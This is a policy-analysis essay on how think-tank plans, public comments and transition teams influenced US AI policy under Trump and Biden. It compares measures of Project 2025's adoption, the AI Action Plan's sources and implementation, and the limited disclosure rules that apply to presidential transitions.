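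Volunteers run the other main count. *Project 2025 tracker is now live* (KeepTrack, 2025) describes pulling nearly 300 "measurable" objectives from the document. By late April 2025 the list had grown to 312 objectives, with 97 complete and 62 in progress, according to Ms. Magazine's *In Just 100 Days, Trump Has Already Attempted to Enact One-Third* (2025). The volunteers had found at least some progress on 51% of their list, while the Center for Progressive Reform found it on 28% of its own at about the same time. Both groups used the same source document and similar rules, but they divided the document into different lists.

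The press has added some confusion. In the summer of 2025, Baio's *Trump is nearly halfway through Project 2025 agenda* reported that the administration had achieved 115 of the 317 objectives on the volunteers' tracker, "about 46 percent". But 115 out of 317 is 36%. The tracker probably gave half credit for unfinished work, because 115 completed objectives plus half of about 62 in progress comes to 46%. Daily Dot noticed the same kind of arithmetic in the tracker's figure for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Project 2025 was listed as 50% implemented there, although a judge had blocked the mass layoffs and the bureau still existed.

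By August 2026, Project 2025 Tracker listed 321 objectives, with 141 done and 70 in progress. The completion rate is 44% if only finished objectives count, 55% with half credit for those in progress, and 66% with full credit for them. The "done" label can also overstate what was achieved. The tracker's volunteers marked "Repeal the Corporate Transparency Act" as complete after the Treasury permanently stopped collecting the ownership data that the 2021 act required from American companies. Only Congress can repeal the act, and a later Treasury secretary could resume collecting the data.

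In June 2026 Heritage told donors that the administration had implemented 53% of Project 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026). Heritage's critics had published the same percentage in February, but their count included actions that were only under way. Heritage did not answer reporters' questions, so it may have borrowed the number. Both sides had reasons to prefer a high figure, since Heritage was raising money and its critics wanted to warn the public.

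### One list, six adoption rates

Education Week's *Excerpts from the Heritage 'Report Card'* (1981) printed the education recommendations with Heritage's verdict on each. A hand count gives 33 verdicts, although Heritage counted 29 recommendations, presumably because it treated some related lines as one.

The wording of a Heritage request could determine whether the same outcome counted as a success or a failure. The administration folded many school programmes into block grants, lump sums that states could spend with few conditions. Heritage had asked it to keep supporting the Teacher Corps, a training programme, and to cut support for teacher centres. Both went into the block grants, and Heritage marked the first request "accomplished" and the second "not done".

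| Rule for counting a recommendation as adopted | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage called it accomplished or adopted, without qualification | 7 of 33 | 21% |
| Also count partial changes, inclusion in block grants and general moves in the right direction | 16 of 33 | 48% |
| Same as the previous rule, but drop five lines too vague to test | 11 of 28 | 39% |
| Keep the vague lines and also count proposals that were awaiting a decision or that Congress had blocked | 24 of 33 | 73% |
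| Count everything except the four flat failures | 29 of 33 | 88% |
| Count only the clear successes that Reagan probably did not already intend | 4 of 33 | 12% |

The five vague lines include Heritage's finding that the department's appointments "generally reflect proper orientation". No one could check that without knowing what orientation Heritage's analyst had in mind. A different reader might drop three lines or eight and disagree about one or two of the others, but the range would still be very wide.

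The last row depends on a guess about Reagan's intentions. He had campaigned on handing programmes to the states, so he would probably have proposed block grants even without Heritage's book. Three of the seven clear successes came through those grants. That leaves four recommendations for which the book might have made a difference, and even those may have had other supporters.

This last adjustment matters most for judging influence, and none of the published scorecards includes it. They measure how closely an administration's actions resemble a document, which helps predict what the administration may do next. Bonta used Project 2025 this way, and his legal preparations would have worked equally well if Trump's staff had never read it.

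### Who should get the credit?

Trump's White House says he is carrying out the agenda he campaigned on. Troy regards Project 2025 as largely standard conservative policy with more of a Trumpist flavour, and Axios' *Trump enacted dozens of Project 2025 goals* (2026) also described many of the goals as "long-held conservative desires". One technology example is the plan's call for space-based missile defence. Soon after taking office, Trump ordered work on the missile shield now known as Golden Dome, and Congress later provided nearly $25 billion for it, according to the American Institute of Physics. But Reagan had announced a research programme on space-based defences in 1983, and Republicans had wanted such a system ever since.

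Rival plans also overlap. Tami Gouveia of Boston University leads a searchable database that tracks both Project 2025 and the rival America First agenda (WBUR, 2025). If both plans called for an order that Trump signed, each organisation could claim it, and adding up their adopted proposals would count the order twice.

Political scientists have long been wary of claims about think tanks' influence. In *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), Donald Abelson argued that no one can measure that influence by a think tank's visibility or its own claims of success, and that researchers should instead examine particular decisions at particular stages of policymaking. Andrew Rich, in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), found that research has its best chance of influence early, while officials are still working out what a problem is. By the time a bill is close to a vote,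 politicians mostly use research to defend positions they already hold. A memo that arrives in November falls between these stages, when the president-elect has usually made the main promises but officials have yet to settle many of the details.

Heritage's record with Reagan fits this reasonably well. Three of the education chapter's nine authors took jobs in the department, and Heritage's analyst gave the department relatively good marks. Elsewhere, the foundation blamed most of its disappointments on slow appointments and on officials who did not accept the president's goals. Heritage therefore explained success largely in terms of personnel, though it also had an obvious interest in seeing more of its friends appointed.

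### The draft AI order of July 2024

Staff at the America First Policy Institute helped write a draft AI order with a section titled "Make America First in AI". The Washington Post revealed the draft on 17 July 2024, during the Republican National Convention. Trump's campaign responded only by citing an old statement that nothing was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his team. The institute called the document an example of the thousands of policy ideas it received each month.

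Four of the draft's proposals are public. Each can be compared with the order Trump signed on 23 January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), and with his administration's later actions.

| Proposal in the draft | January 2025 order | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" | Match, but only for actions taken under Biden's AI order | Match: an order in December 2025 repeated the aim of removing barriers |
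| "Manhattan Projects" for military technology | No match | Partial match: a national project on AI for science, November 2025 |
| "Industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models | No match | Partial match: company commitments with independent audits, September 2026 |
| Secure AI systems from foreign adversaries | No match | Match: an order on cyber defence and theft by adversaries, June 2026 |

The January order matches the draft most closely on regulation. It directed three White House advisers to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 AI order, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. But the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump could easily have ordered such a review without the draft.

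The phrase "human flourishing" also points to the platform. The Republicans promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", and the January order made "human flourishing" one of the purposes of American dominance in AI. But the America First Policy Institute has used the phrase as well, so it does not identify an author. The Post quoted too few words of the draft to allow a fuller search for shared language.

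The November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to build an AI platform for scientific research using federal data, described the challenge as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register). Trump's allies had made the same comparison earlier, but they proposed several projects for military technology, whereas this was a single project for science, linked to the Energy Department and its laboratories. Politicians have compared ambitious research programmes to the Manhattan Project for decades, so the shared comparison is weak evidence of a connection.

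In June 2026, almost two years after the draft, Trump signed an order that matched its security proposal. The order was meant to harden government and private systems "against external threats" and to protect American technology from theft by adversaries (Federal Register (2026)). The timing suggests a more immediate cause than the draft. In April the AI company Anthropic had announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit security flaws in software, and this caused alarm in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

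The proposal for industry-led evaluation is the most informative of the four because it was the most unusual. The January order contained nothing like it, and the June 2026 order went largely in the opposite direction. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the June order assigned classified testing of AI models to the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence agency, and set up a voluntary, government-managed review before release. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, a change that, like the June order, put testing more firmly in government hands.

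Industry gained a larger role in September 2026, when six companies agreed with Trump on a safety plan that included independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the arrangement as self-regulatory. The companies' promises did not create an agency. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had suggested that the administration and the industry might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a regulator would be much closer to what the draft proposed.

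The comparison shows that people around Trump had written down several of his later policies six months before he took office, but it is much weaker evidence that the draft caused those policies. The proposal matched soonest was the one with the widest support among Republicans, and the most distinctive proposal was only partly matched after two years. If the January order had been written from the draft, it would probably have included some of the draft's less common ideas too.

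The trade association SIIA could make a similar claim to success. In December 2024 it asked for federal policy to override the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and a year later Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). But large AI companies had been asking for much the same thing, and SIIA's request alone is weak evidence of who persuaded him.

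Policy can also shape a memo. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda*, published in November 2025 or later, praised Trump's order against "woke AI" in government and cited his order on exporting American AI technology to support its own call to spread that technology. A later reader who compared the agenda with federal policy without checking the dates could easily credit the institute with orders that Trump had signed before the agenda was written.

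## How do first-hundred-days plans take in outside advice?

Many agenda memos tell a new president what to do in the first hundred days. Incoming administrations write their own plans for the same period, listing early actions and the reviews that their first orders will start. The hundred-day benchmark dates from 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt took office during a financial crisis and Congress passed 15 major laws in his first hundred days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The First Year* (2001).

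Franklin Roosevelt had a huge majority in Congress, a discredited predecessor and an emergency that nearly everyone recognised. Congress passed some of his bills after as little as an hour of debate. Journalists have graded new presidents at the hundred-day mark ever since, although few presidents have started with comparable advantages.

### Do early proposals pass more often?

Political scientists call a new president's early period of goodwill a honeymoon. Dominguez (2002), in *The President’s Honeymoon with Congress*, tested whether it extends to Congress by calculating how often presidents won roll-call votes on which they had stated a position. Dominguez excluded votes on nominees because the Senate confirms almost all of them.

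In the first years of six presidents between John F. Kennedy and Bill Clinton, the president's side won 86% of these votes in the first hundred days, 79% in the second hundred and 70% in the third. In the same months of later years, presidents won 65%. The study's final version, published in 2005, put the first-year figures at 88%, 78% and 74%, according to Pacific Standard's *Congratulations, Obama. Here’s Your Decay Curve*.

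Dominguez found that presidents took positions on a larger share of votes early in the first year than later, so their early success probably did not come from taking positions only on votes they expected to win. Neither the size of a president's election victory nor approval ratings, which barely changed over the year, explained the early success.

Most of the first-hundred-days advantage came in chambers that the opposing party controlled. There, presidents won 83% of votes in the first hundred days of their first year and 52% in the same months of later years. In chambers that their own party controlled, they won 89% and 86% over the same periods. Trump's party controlled both chambers in January 2025, so this research gives little reason to expect that Congress would have been especially supportive of him that spring.

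Congress eventually enacted about 6.6% of what presidents proposed in the first hundred days of their first year, nearly three times the 2.3% rate for the same months of later years. Presidents made 82 proposals on average in that first period, so about five became law. Even if a think tank got its idea into a president's opening message to Congress, it could expect the proposal to fail about fourteen times out of fifteen.

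Six presidents are a small sample, and one of them, George H. W. Bush, had no honeymoon by this measure. Ronald Reagan's perfect early score in the House in 1981 rested on two votes. The scores also count a procedural motion as much as a budget, although Dominguez found much the same honeymoon when counting only votes on final passage of bills. Presidents did no better in their first year when measured by a list of historically important laws. More of these laws passed in the second year of a Congress, probably because major bills take time to write and negotiate.

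John Frendreis and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2001. They counted the laws that Congress passed in the first hundred days of presidencies between 1897 and 1995, and compared the totals with those for the first hundred days after midterm elections. With a couple of exceptions, the difference was small. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain research, points out that this study counted all laws, whether or not the president wanted them, while Dominguez measured how often the president prevailed. So Congress could pass no more laws than usual in a president's first hundred days and still give the president more of what he asked for.

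Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who advised three presidents, thought the honeymoon mattered little because goodwill between the parties fades after about six months, before most controversial bills reach their final votes. He considered the opening months "marginally advantageous" but "exceptionally hazardous", since new presidents do not yet know much of what they need to know. His example was Reagan, who sent Congress large tax cuts before his budget office could calculate their effect.

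### Orders that start a clock

These studies all concern Congress, but a new president can sign an executive order without any votes. The president often has an aim but no detailed policy, so the order states the aim and gives officials a fixed number of days to produce a plan. In 2009, Barack Obama similarly gave officials sixty days to review cybersecurity. Trump signed his AI order on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Joe Biden's, and gave officials 180 days to produce an "action plan". The new order stated its AI policy in one sentence, and the deadline gave officials time to develop the rest, as the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observed.

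When a new administration publicly sets a deadline for a policy plan, outside groups get a second chance to offer proposals after inauguration. Before 20 January, they compete to get proposals into draft orders that few people can see. Afterwards, they know the plan's subject and due date, and the officials writing it need material. The responsible office can also publish a request for information, which invites advice from anyone, including groups that had no friends on the transition team or that backed the losing candidate. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Seeks Input on AI Action Plan* (2025) described one such request as a chance to comment while the new administration was still reassessing its predecessor's AI policy.

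Dean Ball, who wrote most of the AI Action Plan, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that agencies carry out the parts of executive orders that have deadlines. In his experience, a scheduled presidential speech works even better, because nobody wants to be unprepared for it.

### Ten thousand comments

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, took public comments on an artificial intelligence action plan from 6 February to 15 March. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) listed about twenty possible topics, from chips and electricity to privacy and copyright. It encouraged concrete proposals and limited each response to 15 pages. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Lynne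 Parker, a senior official in the science office, said the administration looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas".

The formal notice committed officials only to taking comments "into consideration", and it required respondents to include a statement allowing the government to reuse their text "without attribution". Drafters could therefore copy a proposal word for word without saying where it came from.

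Established organisations were ready to respond. The day after the request appeared, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) encouraged its members to answer and said it would write an overarching response on the importance of standards developed by the private sector. NITRD (2025), the federal office that collected the comments, said officials would consider them again when updating the government's AI research strategy.

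On 24 April the White House (2025) announced that it had published more than 10,000 comments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations and make them searchable. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counted 10,068 submissions, about 93% of them from individuals. About 95% of the individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on effects on artists. Most were very short and hostile to AI, and contained no policy proposal.

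IFP found 721 submissions from organisations, which it considered the most likely to contain substantive ideas. Its software extracted 4,784 recommendations in all and sorted them into 20 overlapping topics. There were 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, 662 on talent and education, 605 on evidence of AI's risks and 194 on export controls. These numbers depend partly on how the software divided the text, since it could extract one recommendation or several from a single paragraph.

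Different kinds of organisation had different priorities:

- think tanks tended to write about security and export controls;
- universities concentrated on basic science and infrastructure;
- industry associations asked for infrastructure and deregulation;
- advocacy groups focused on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property;
- developers of the most advanced AI models emphasised infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

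Companies and industry groups gave conflicting advice, so no plan could have satisfied all of them. Just Security, a law and policy site, compared submissions from well-known organisations and found that OpenAI wanted the law to keep allowing AI training on copyrighted work, which it called a matter of national security. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, wanted AI developers to negotiate licences. Anthropic pressed for action against the smuggling of advanced chips to China, while Google was more worried about the burden that export rules placed on American cloud companies.

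### What the plan took up

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July, almost exactly 180 days after the order. It contained around ninety recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Issues Executive Orders* (2025) explains that Trump signed three orders the same day to carry out key parts of the plan. One barred agencies from buying AI models with an ideological bias, another sped up permits for data centres, and the third promoted exports of American AI technology. Unlike the plan's recommendations, these orders bind agencies.

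The IAPP published a comparison of the comments with the plan, focusing on 755 submissions from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations. It separates the plan's actions that matched significant trends in the comments from those that seemed to come from the administration's own priorities. It does not specify how common a request had to be to count as a trend, and it gives no totals for each topic, so another reader might have classified some actions differently. The 755 submissions equal the total minus the 9,313 that IFP counted as coming from individuals, which suggests that both analyses covered nearly the same organisations.

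The table below combines the IAPP's comparison with the requests that IFP and Just Security described and O'Melveny's summary of the plan.

| Topic | Who asked for what | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Most individuals objected to AI's use of creative work; publishers wanted licences; OpenAI and Google wanted to keep fair use | Nothing |
| Data centres and power | AI companies and industry groups wanted faster permits and more electricity | Faster permits and improvements to the grid |
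| State AI laws | Google, OpenAI and Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted federal law to override them | Advice to limit some grants to states with burdensome AI rules |
| Testing advanced models | Anthropic and others wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it legal powers | A testing role for the institute under its new name, CAISI, without new legal powers |
| Export controls | Think tanks mostly wanted stronger controls; Google wanted lighter burdens | Closer monitoring, possible location checks on chips, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines |
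| Open models | Several think tanks and a civil liberties group wanted support for them | Support, including better access to computing power |
| Training and education | Universities, Amazon and Google wanted investment | Programmes for schools and workers |
| Privacy and high-risk uses | Many organisations wanted a privacy law and guardrails | Neither |
| "Woke AI" | A few organisations raised it | A priority, with its own executive order |

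The companies tended to get what they asked for when agencies could act alone, as with permits. Their request to override state laws needed Congress, and the plan contained only a weaker substitute. Ball said he limited the recommendations to steps that agencies could take under existing laws and budgets, which also helps explain the absence of a privacy law. But that limit does not explain why the plan did not call for stricter rules on agencies' own high-risk uses of AI, which civil liberties groups wanted and agencies could have written without a new law.

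Individuals sent more than nine in ten submissions, and most of them wrote about copyright, which the plan did not address. Trump mentioned copyright in his speech announcing the plan, but he argued that enforcement should not hold back innovation.

### Did the comments change the text?

Ball, the main drafter, joined the science office in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, a month after the comment period closed. He told Statecraft that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version. He had done most of the research behind it before entering government. In August he returned to his former employer, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. He was an outside adviser who spent four months in government, much like the memo writers who joined earlier transition teams.

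Ball said many comments were very helpful and a few were extremely useful. He singled out specific, practical proposals on electricity for data centres, which helped him learn a subject he knew less well. Other comments raised matters he had never considered, such as the views of dairy farmers. He wanted to add a section on agriculture but did not find enough actions he could confidently recommend.

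In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), Ball recalled having as little as 20 minutes to decide complicated questions, so he had little time to develop half-finished ideas. As with agenda memos, the most specific comments were probably the easiest to use.

Negotiations with agencies took up most of the next two and a half months. Ball sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, in what he described as 20 to 40 separate processes. He did this partly to prevent leaks and delays. It probably also kept an outside group with a contact in one department from learning much about the rest of the plan. Other White House offices saw the whole text about a month before publication. The public had commented on a list of topics before Ball's draft existed, so they had no text to criticise.

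Ball's admission that he did most of the research beforehand makes the consultation look less important. It is more credible because he had an interest in defending both the plan and the consultation. Together with the dates, it suggests that the comments improved particular passages of a plan whose main ideas were already in place. The industry's praise for the plan adds little evidence either way. Business Roundtable, for example, had asked for more workforce training, and in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) it welcomed the plan's support for this, but many others had asked for the same thing.

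Governments rarely explain how comments affect their AI policies. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, asking who took part, what information the government gave them and whether it showed how it had used their answers. The American consultation, held in 2024 under Biden, covered AI models that anyone can download. The government received 326 comments, and an official said it had "listened to concerns", but its report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure. Australia did best, linking public concerns to specific measures such as a temporary expert group, but Aaronson and Moreno still did not rate it as responsive.

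The study did not cover the Action Plan, but the rule on reuse without attribution made the same problem likely there. Its method relies on what governments publish, so it would miss a comment that taught an official something and left no trace, as the ones on electricity did for Ball. Ball's account and the study's finding can both be right, because some comments helped him but the public has only his word for which kinds they were.

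### What agencies have carried out

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, is the most detailed audit of the plan's first year. It counts 103 recommendations, more than the usual figure of about ninety, and judges their status as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
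| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Complete" here means only that an agency finished a public administrative product, such as a programme or a piece of guidance, not that the product achieved its purpose. Some of the unverifiable recommendations may involve secret work, and agencies may have ignored others.

Agencies made the most progress where they could act by issuing documents or setting up programmes. CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese AI models, though the public record does not yet show how other agencies use the results. The General Services Administration negotiated agreements that make it easier for agencies to buy commercial AI tools. The National Science Foundation reported that a shared computing programme had supported more than 600 research teams. But no agency created the financial market for computing power that the plan proposed.

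Construction has been slower. Officials brought data-centre projects into a faster permitting process and selected federal sites for others, but the audit found no completed data centre or extra electricity that it could attribute to the plan. Some of the early progress also continued existing work, since the Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out.

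Ball's claim about deadlines is only partly right. The July order on exports gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish a programme. The programme had received 78 applications by August 2026, but the department had not publicly named any winning package or reached a financing agreement for one. A deadline can make an agency open a programme, but it has less influence on the companies, banks and foreign governments that must agree to take part.

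Whitford and Dress (2026) reported in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House had departed from the AI Action Plan in responding to security vulnerabilities, even though the plan's emphasis on national security looked far-sighted after a year of rapid gains in AI's cyber abilities.

On state AI laws, by contrast, the administration has gone well beyond the plan and moved closer to what the companies requested in March 2025. Trump's December 2025 order set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge, and the next month the Justice Department created a task force to fight them in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection and zoning.

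## Who gets heard in a transition, and what must be disclosed?

The White House published what Google and the News/Media Alliance told the government about AI in March 2025, but the public has no similar right to read the memos Trump's transition team received a few months earlier. A transition team prepares government decisions, but it is legally a private organisation, and most rules for disclosing outside influence apply only to government bodies.

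### Which rules apply, and when

In *The Law of Presidential Transitions* (Yale Law Journal, 2020), Zoffer called transitions "essentially lawless". Zoffer had worked on Hillary Clinton's pre-election transition team in 2016 while on leave from the consultancy McKinsey. The article draws on interviews with 20 people, mostly veterans of several transitions.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Tax reporting for nonprofits; the 1799 ban on private citizens conducting foreign policy | Always |
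| Ethics plan and signed code of conduct | If the team signs the White House agreement on access to agencies |
| $5,000 limit on each donor; publication of donors and amounts | If the team accepts GSA's services |
| Publication of the names, recent employers and funding of people sent into agencies | If the team accepts GSA's services |
| Most federal conflict-of-interest, record-keeping and freedom-of-information law | Only once a person or document is inside the government |

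The law against bribery is slightly broader because it covers anyone already chosen for a federal post, but it does not cover a volunteer who goes back to a company in January. Some former officials also face a one-year ban on contacting the agency they left. According to the Justice Department's *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 207(c) to President-Elect’s Transition Team*, the ban applies to transition staff who draw a salary from a private employer, but not to those who live on their own money or receive only public funds.

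The ethics plan is the main safeguard for a team that signs only the White House agreement. Under the U.S. Congress' *Presidential Transition Enhancement Act of 2019* (2020), the plan must explain how the winning candidate will handle their own conflicts of interest and name the people who will enforce the team's ethics code, and the team must publish the plan on GSA's website. But the conflict rule covers only "particular matters involving specific parties", which in federal ethics law usually means something like a contract or a lawsuit. An AI company's employee might have to stay out of a dispute over that company's contract but could still help write general AI policy. The act also leaves enforcement to the team. Dismissal was the only real sanction in the earlier, voluntary codes, and one of Obama's transition lawyers described them to Zoffer as "more aspirational documents than anything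 else".

The $5,000 limit may also have a large gap. Obama's transition team concluded in 2008 that the limit did not cover in-kind gifts. If that reading is correct, a company can lend a transition an employee for eleven weeks, or a think tank can give it a set of draft orders, and neither gift counts toward the limit.

### Does the law on advisory committees reach a transition?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires outside groups that advise the executive branch to have a balanced membership, meet in public and keep records that anyone can inspect. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain advice, as the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen explained when it argued that the act should bind the planned Department of Government Efficiency. A president-elect is neither a president nor an agency, so the act's wording seems to exclude transition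 teams, although no court appears to have ruled on exactly that question.

The Justice Department's *Transition Team FOIA Issues* (1988) took a similar view of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request agency records. It reasoned that a transition team answers only to the president-elect and is therefore outside the executive branch. Two courts had also held that transition papers an appointee brought to an agency remained personal property, at least while nobody used them for official work. Teams have no general duty to keep their papers either. An aide from Trump's first transition told Zoffer, "We got rid of almost everything."

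The timing of advice can affect how much the public learns. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy planned their cost-cutting operation during the 2024–25 transition, but Public Citizen and two other organisations sued over it under the advisory committee law only on 20 January 2025, after Trump had signed the order creating it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. A year later a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the same law with its Climate Working Group, which helped the administration's effort to undo a finding on greenhouse gases (Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026)). If the group had given the same advice to the transition team in December 2024, it probably could have legally worked in private.

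A transition team can choose to disclose more than the law requires. In December 2008, Obama's team promised to post online the documents that outside organisations brought to its official meetings, so the public could read and comment on them. Later teams did not have to do the same.

### How the 2024–25 team avoided disclosure

Trump's team avoided the rules on donors and staff by turning down GSA's help. Susie Wiles suggested that this would save taxpayers money. Kathryn Dunn Tenpas, who studies transitions at the University of Virginia's Miller Center, told CBS News that the team probably wanted to keep its donors private (*Trump team signs some, but not all, critical transition documents*). Monti and colleagues, who interviewed people on both sides of the negotiations, similarly conclude that the team declined the help to avoid the disclosure rules.

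GSA had told the team that signing alone would not trigger disclosure, which would become mandatory only if the team used the services. The team wanted certainty and did not get it. It still had a reason to keep negotiating because it needed help from the FBI, the National Archives and the Postal Service. Once officials worked out that those agencies could assist it under other laws, the team had little reason to sign. NOTUS's *Donald Trump Still Hasn’t Disclosed His Secret Transition Funders* noted some legal doubt over whether accepting security clearances should have triggered the disclosure rules anyway, but the team did not read the law that way.

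Tenpas's second reason was that emails on government computers would be open to freedom-of-information requests. This reason is legally weaker, because a federal court ruled in 2019 that transition records held by GSA were not subject to such requests. Trump's advisers had another reason to distrust government servers. In 2017, GSA gave his first transition's emails to Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election.

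Wiles promised in November 2024 that the team would voluntarily name its donors, but it had not done so by the customary date of 19 February. About a year after the promise, the team released 46 names, including the investors Jeff Yass and Paul Singer and several people Trump had since appointed to office, according to a New York Times story excerpted by the Partnership for Public Service. The team said it had raised slightly more than $14 million and spent $13.7 million. It gave no individual amounts, and The Daily Beast noted that it also left out addresses, hometowns and professions.

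If the list of 46 donors is complete, the average gift was about $300,000, roughly sixty times the $5,000 limit the team would have faced if it had accepted GSA's help. The size of the gifts doesn't show that a donor bought a policy. A spokeswoman said that Trump "is not bought by anyone", and no public evidence links a particular gift to a particular decision. But nobody could look for such links while the team was choosing officials and drafting orders.

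The public also never received the official list of people who entered the agencies, with their employers and the source of their pay. Trump's first transition had published its teams, which let Public Citizen check members against lobbying records and describe their corporate ties. Outsiders had to identify the 2024 team's members from press reports. The team did publish its ethics plan, and the Office of Government Ethics completed the usual financial reviews of senior nominees at record speed. Those reviews did not cover people who advised the transition but never joined the government.

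The public could learn more about who funded the inauguration than about who funded the transition planning. By early January 2025, Trump had raised at least $150 million for his inauguration, including large donations from Silicon Valley and Wall Street (Fortune (2025)). Some of these donations soon appeared in mandatory lobbying reports, including millions of dollars from cryptocurrency platforms.

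### Who was in the room

Much of what is known about companies' place in the 2020 transition comes from the Biden team's published list of reviewers and their most recent employers. A strategist from Amazon's cloud computing business and employees of Lyft and Airbnb were in the group reviewing the White House budget office, whose rules shape how every agency buys technology. Another Amazon employee helped review the State Department. These company employees were a small minority of the 500 or more reviewers, many of whom came from universities, nonprofits and earlier administrations. Their presence did not guarantee friendly policy, as Biden later appointed Lina Khan, a prominent critic of Amazon, to lead the Federal Trade Commission. The list showed possible conflicts of interest but not what anyone recommended.

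For 2024–25, most of the evidence comes from people's own accounts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told The Free Press in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago since the election. David Sacks, an investor who helped shape the administration's early AI policy, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Conflict-of-interest law then applied to him, and the White House published waivers that let him work on both subjects while keeping some investments. No rule had required a similar document for the weeks before the inauguration. In 2016, reporters could not confirm that Peter Thiel, an investor on Trump's first transition team, had signed its ethics code.

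The human rights community is "often underrepresented" in formal transition planning, according to *A Rights-Respecting Digital Policy Agenda* (Wainscott, Metzger and colleagues, 2021). The project, based at Stanford University, interviewed rights experts and listed 22 by name. Almost all who discussed AI wanted a clear strategy for governing it before officials took up any single rule. They also wanted early limits on systems already in use, such as police facial recognition, and consultation with the people those systems affect.

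The project did not count meetings or compare different groups' access, so its claim of exclusion rests on the experience of people with a stake in the issue. Still, the claim fits other evidence fairly well. Civil liberties groups were free to comment in a public consultation on Trump's AI Action Plan, but the plan gave them little of what they wanted.

### RAND and the dispute over Biden's AI order

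The sharpest dispute over hidden authorship concerns an executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023, nearly three years into his term. That December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a nonprofit research institute that works largely for the government, had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. Politico relied on a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Earlier that year, RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House and belonged to a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

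In October 2023 Politico had also described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, also funded by Open Philanthropy, which places technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics argued that this network drew officials' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that the resulting rules would suit the leading AI companies, which could afford to comply.

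RAND confirmed that its staff had taken part and replied that it existed to share research and expertise with policymakers. Matheny had told staff that the National Security Council and the defence and homeland security departments were worried about catastrophic risks and had asked RAND for analysis. Horizon said its fellowships did not pursue particular policy goals.

RAND has confirmed that it helped draft the order. It is much less clear whether the money shaped the text, because Matheny and some of his colleagues had worked on the dangers of AI before the grants, and a funder may choose researchers who already share its concerns. The story about the fellows is even weaker evidence about the order, because it appeared about two weeks before Biden signed and dealt largely with Congress.

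Much of the background was public, since Open Philanthropy lists its grants and Anthropic had announced Matheny's role, but a reader of the order had no way to know that RAND's staff had worked on it. This work happened inside the government, where the ethics and records laws already applied. Extending those laws to transitions would therefore help with financial conflicts but would mostly not reveal who drafted what.

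### Expertise, partisanship and secrecy

RAND's defence is serious because few officials in 2023 had built or tested a large AI model, and a government that refused outside help would have written worse rules. Transitions depend on outsiders even more, because they are short and many team members never receive a government job. One transition lawyer told Zoffer that making members cut all ties with their employers would keep out many qualified people.

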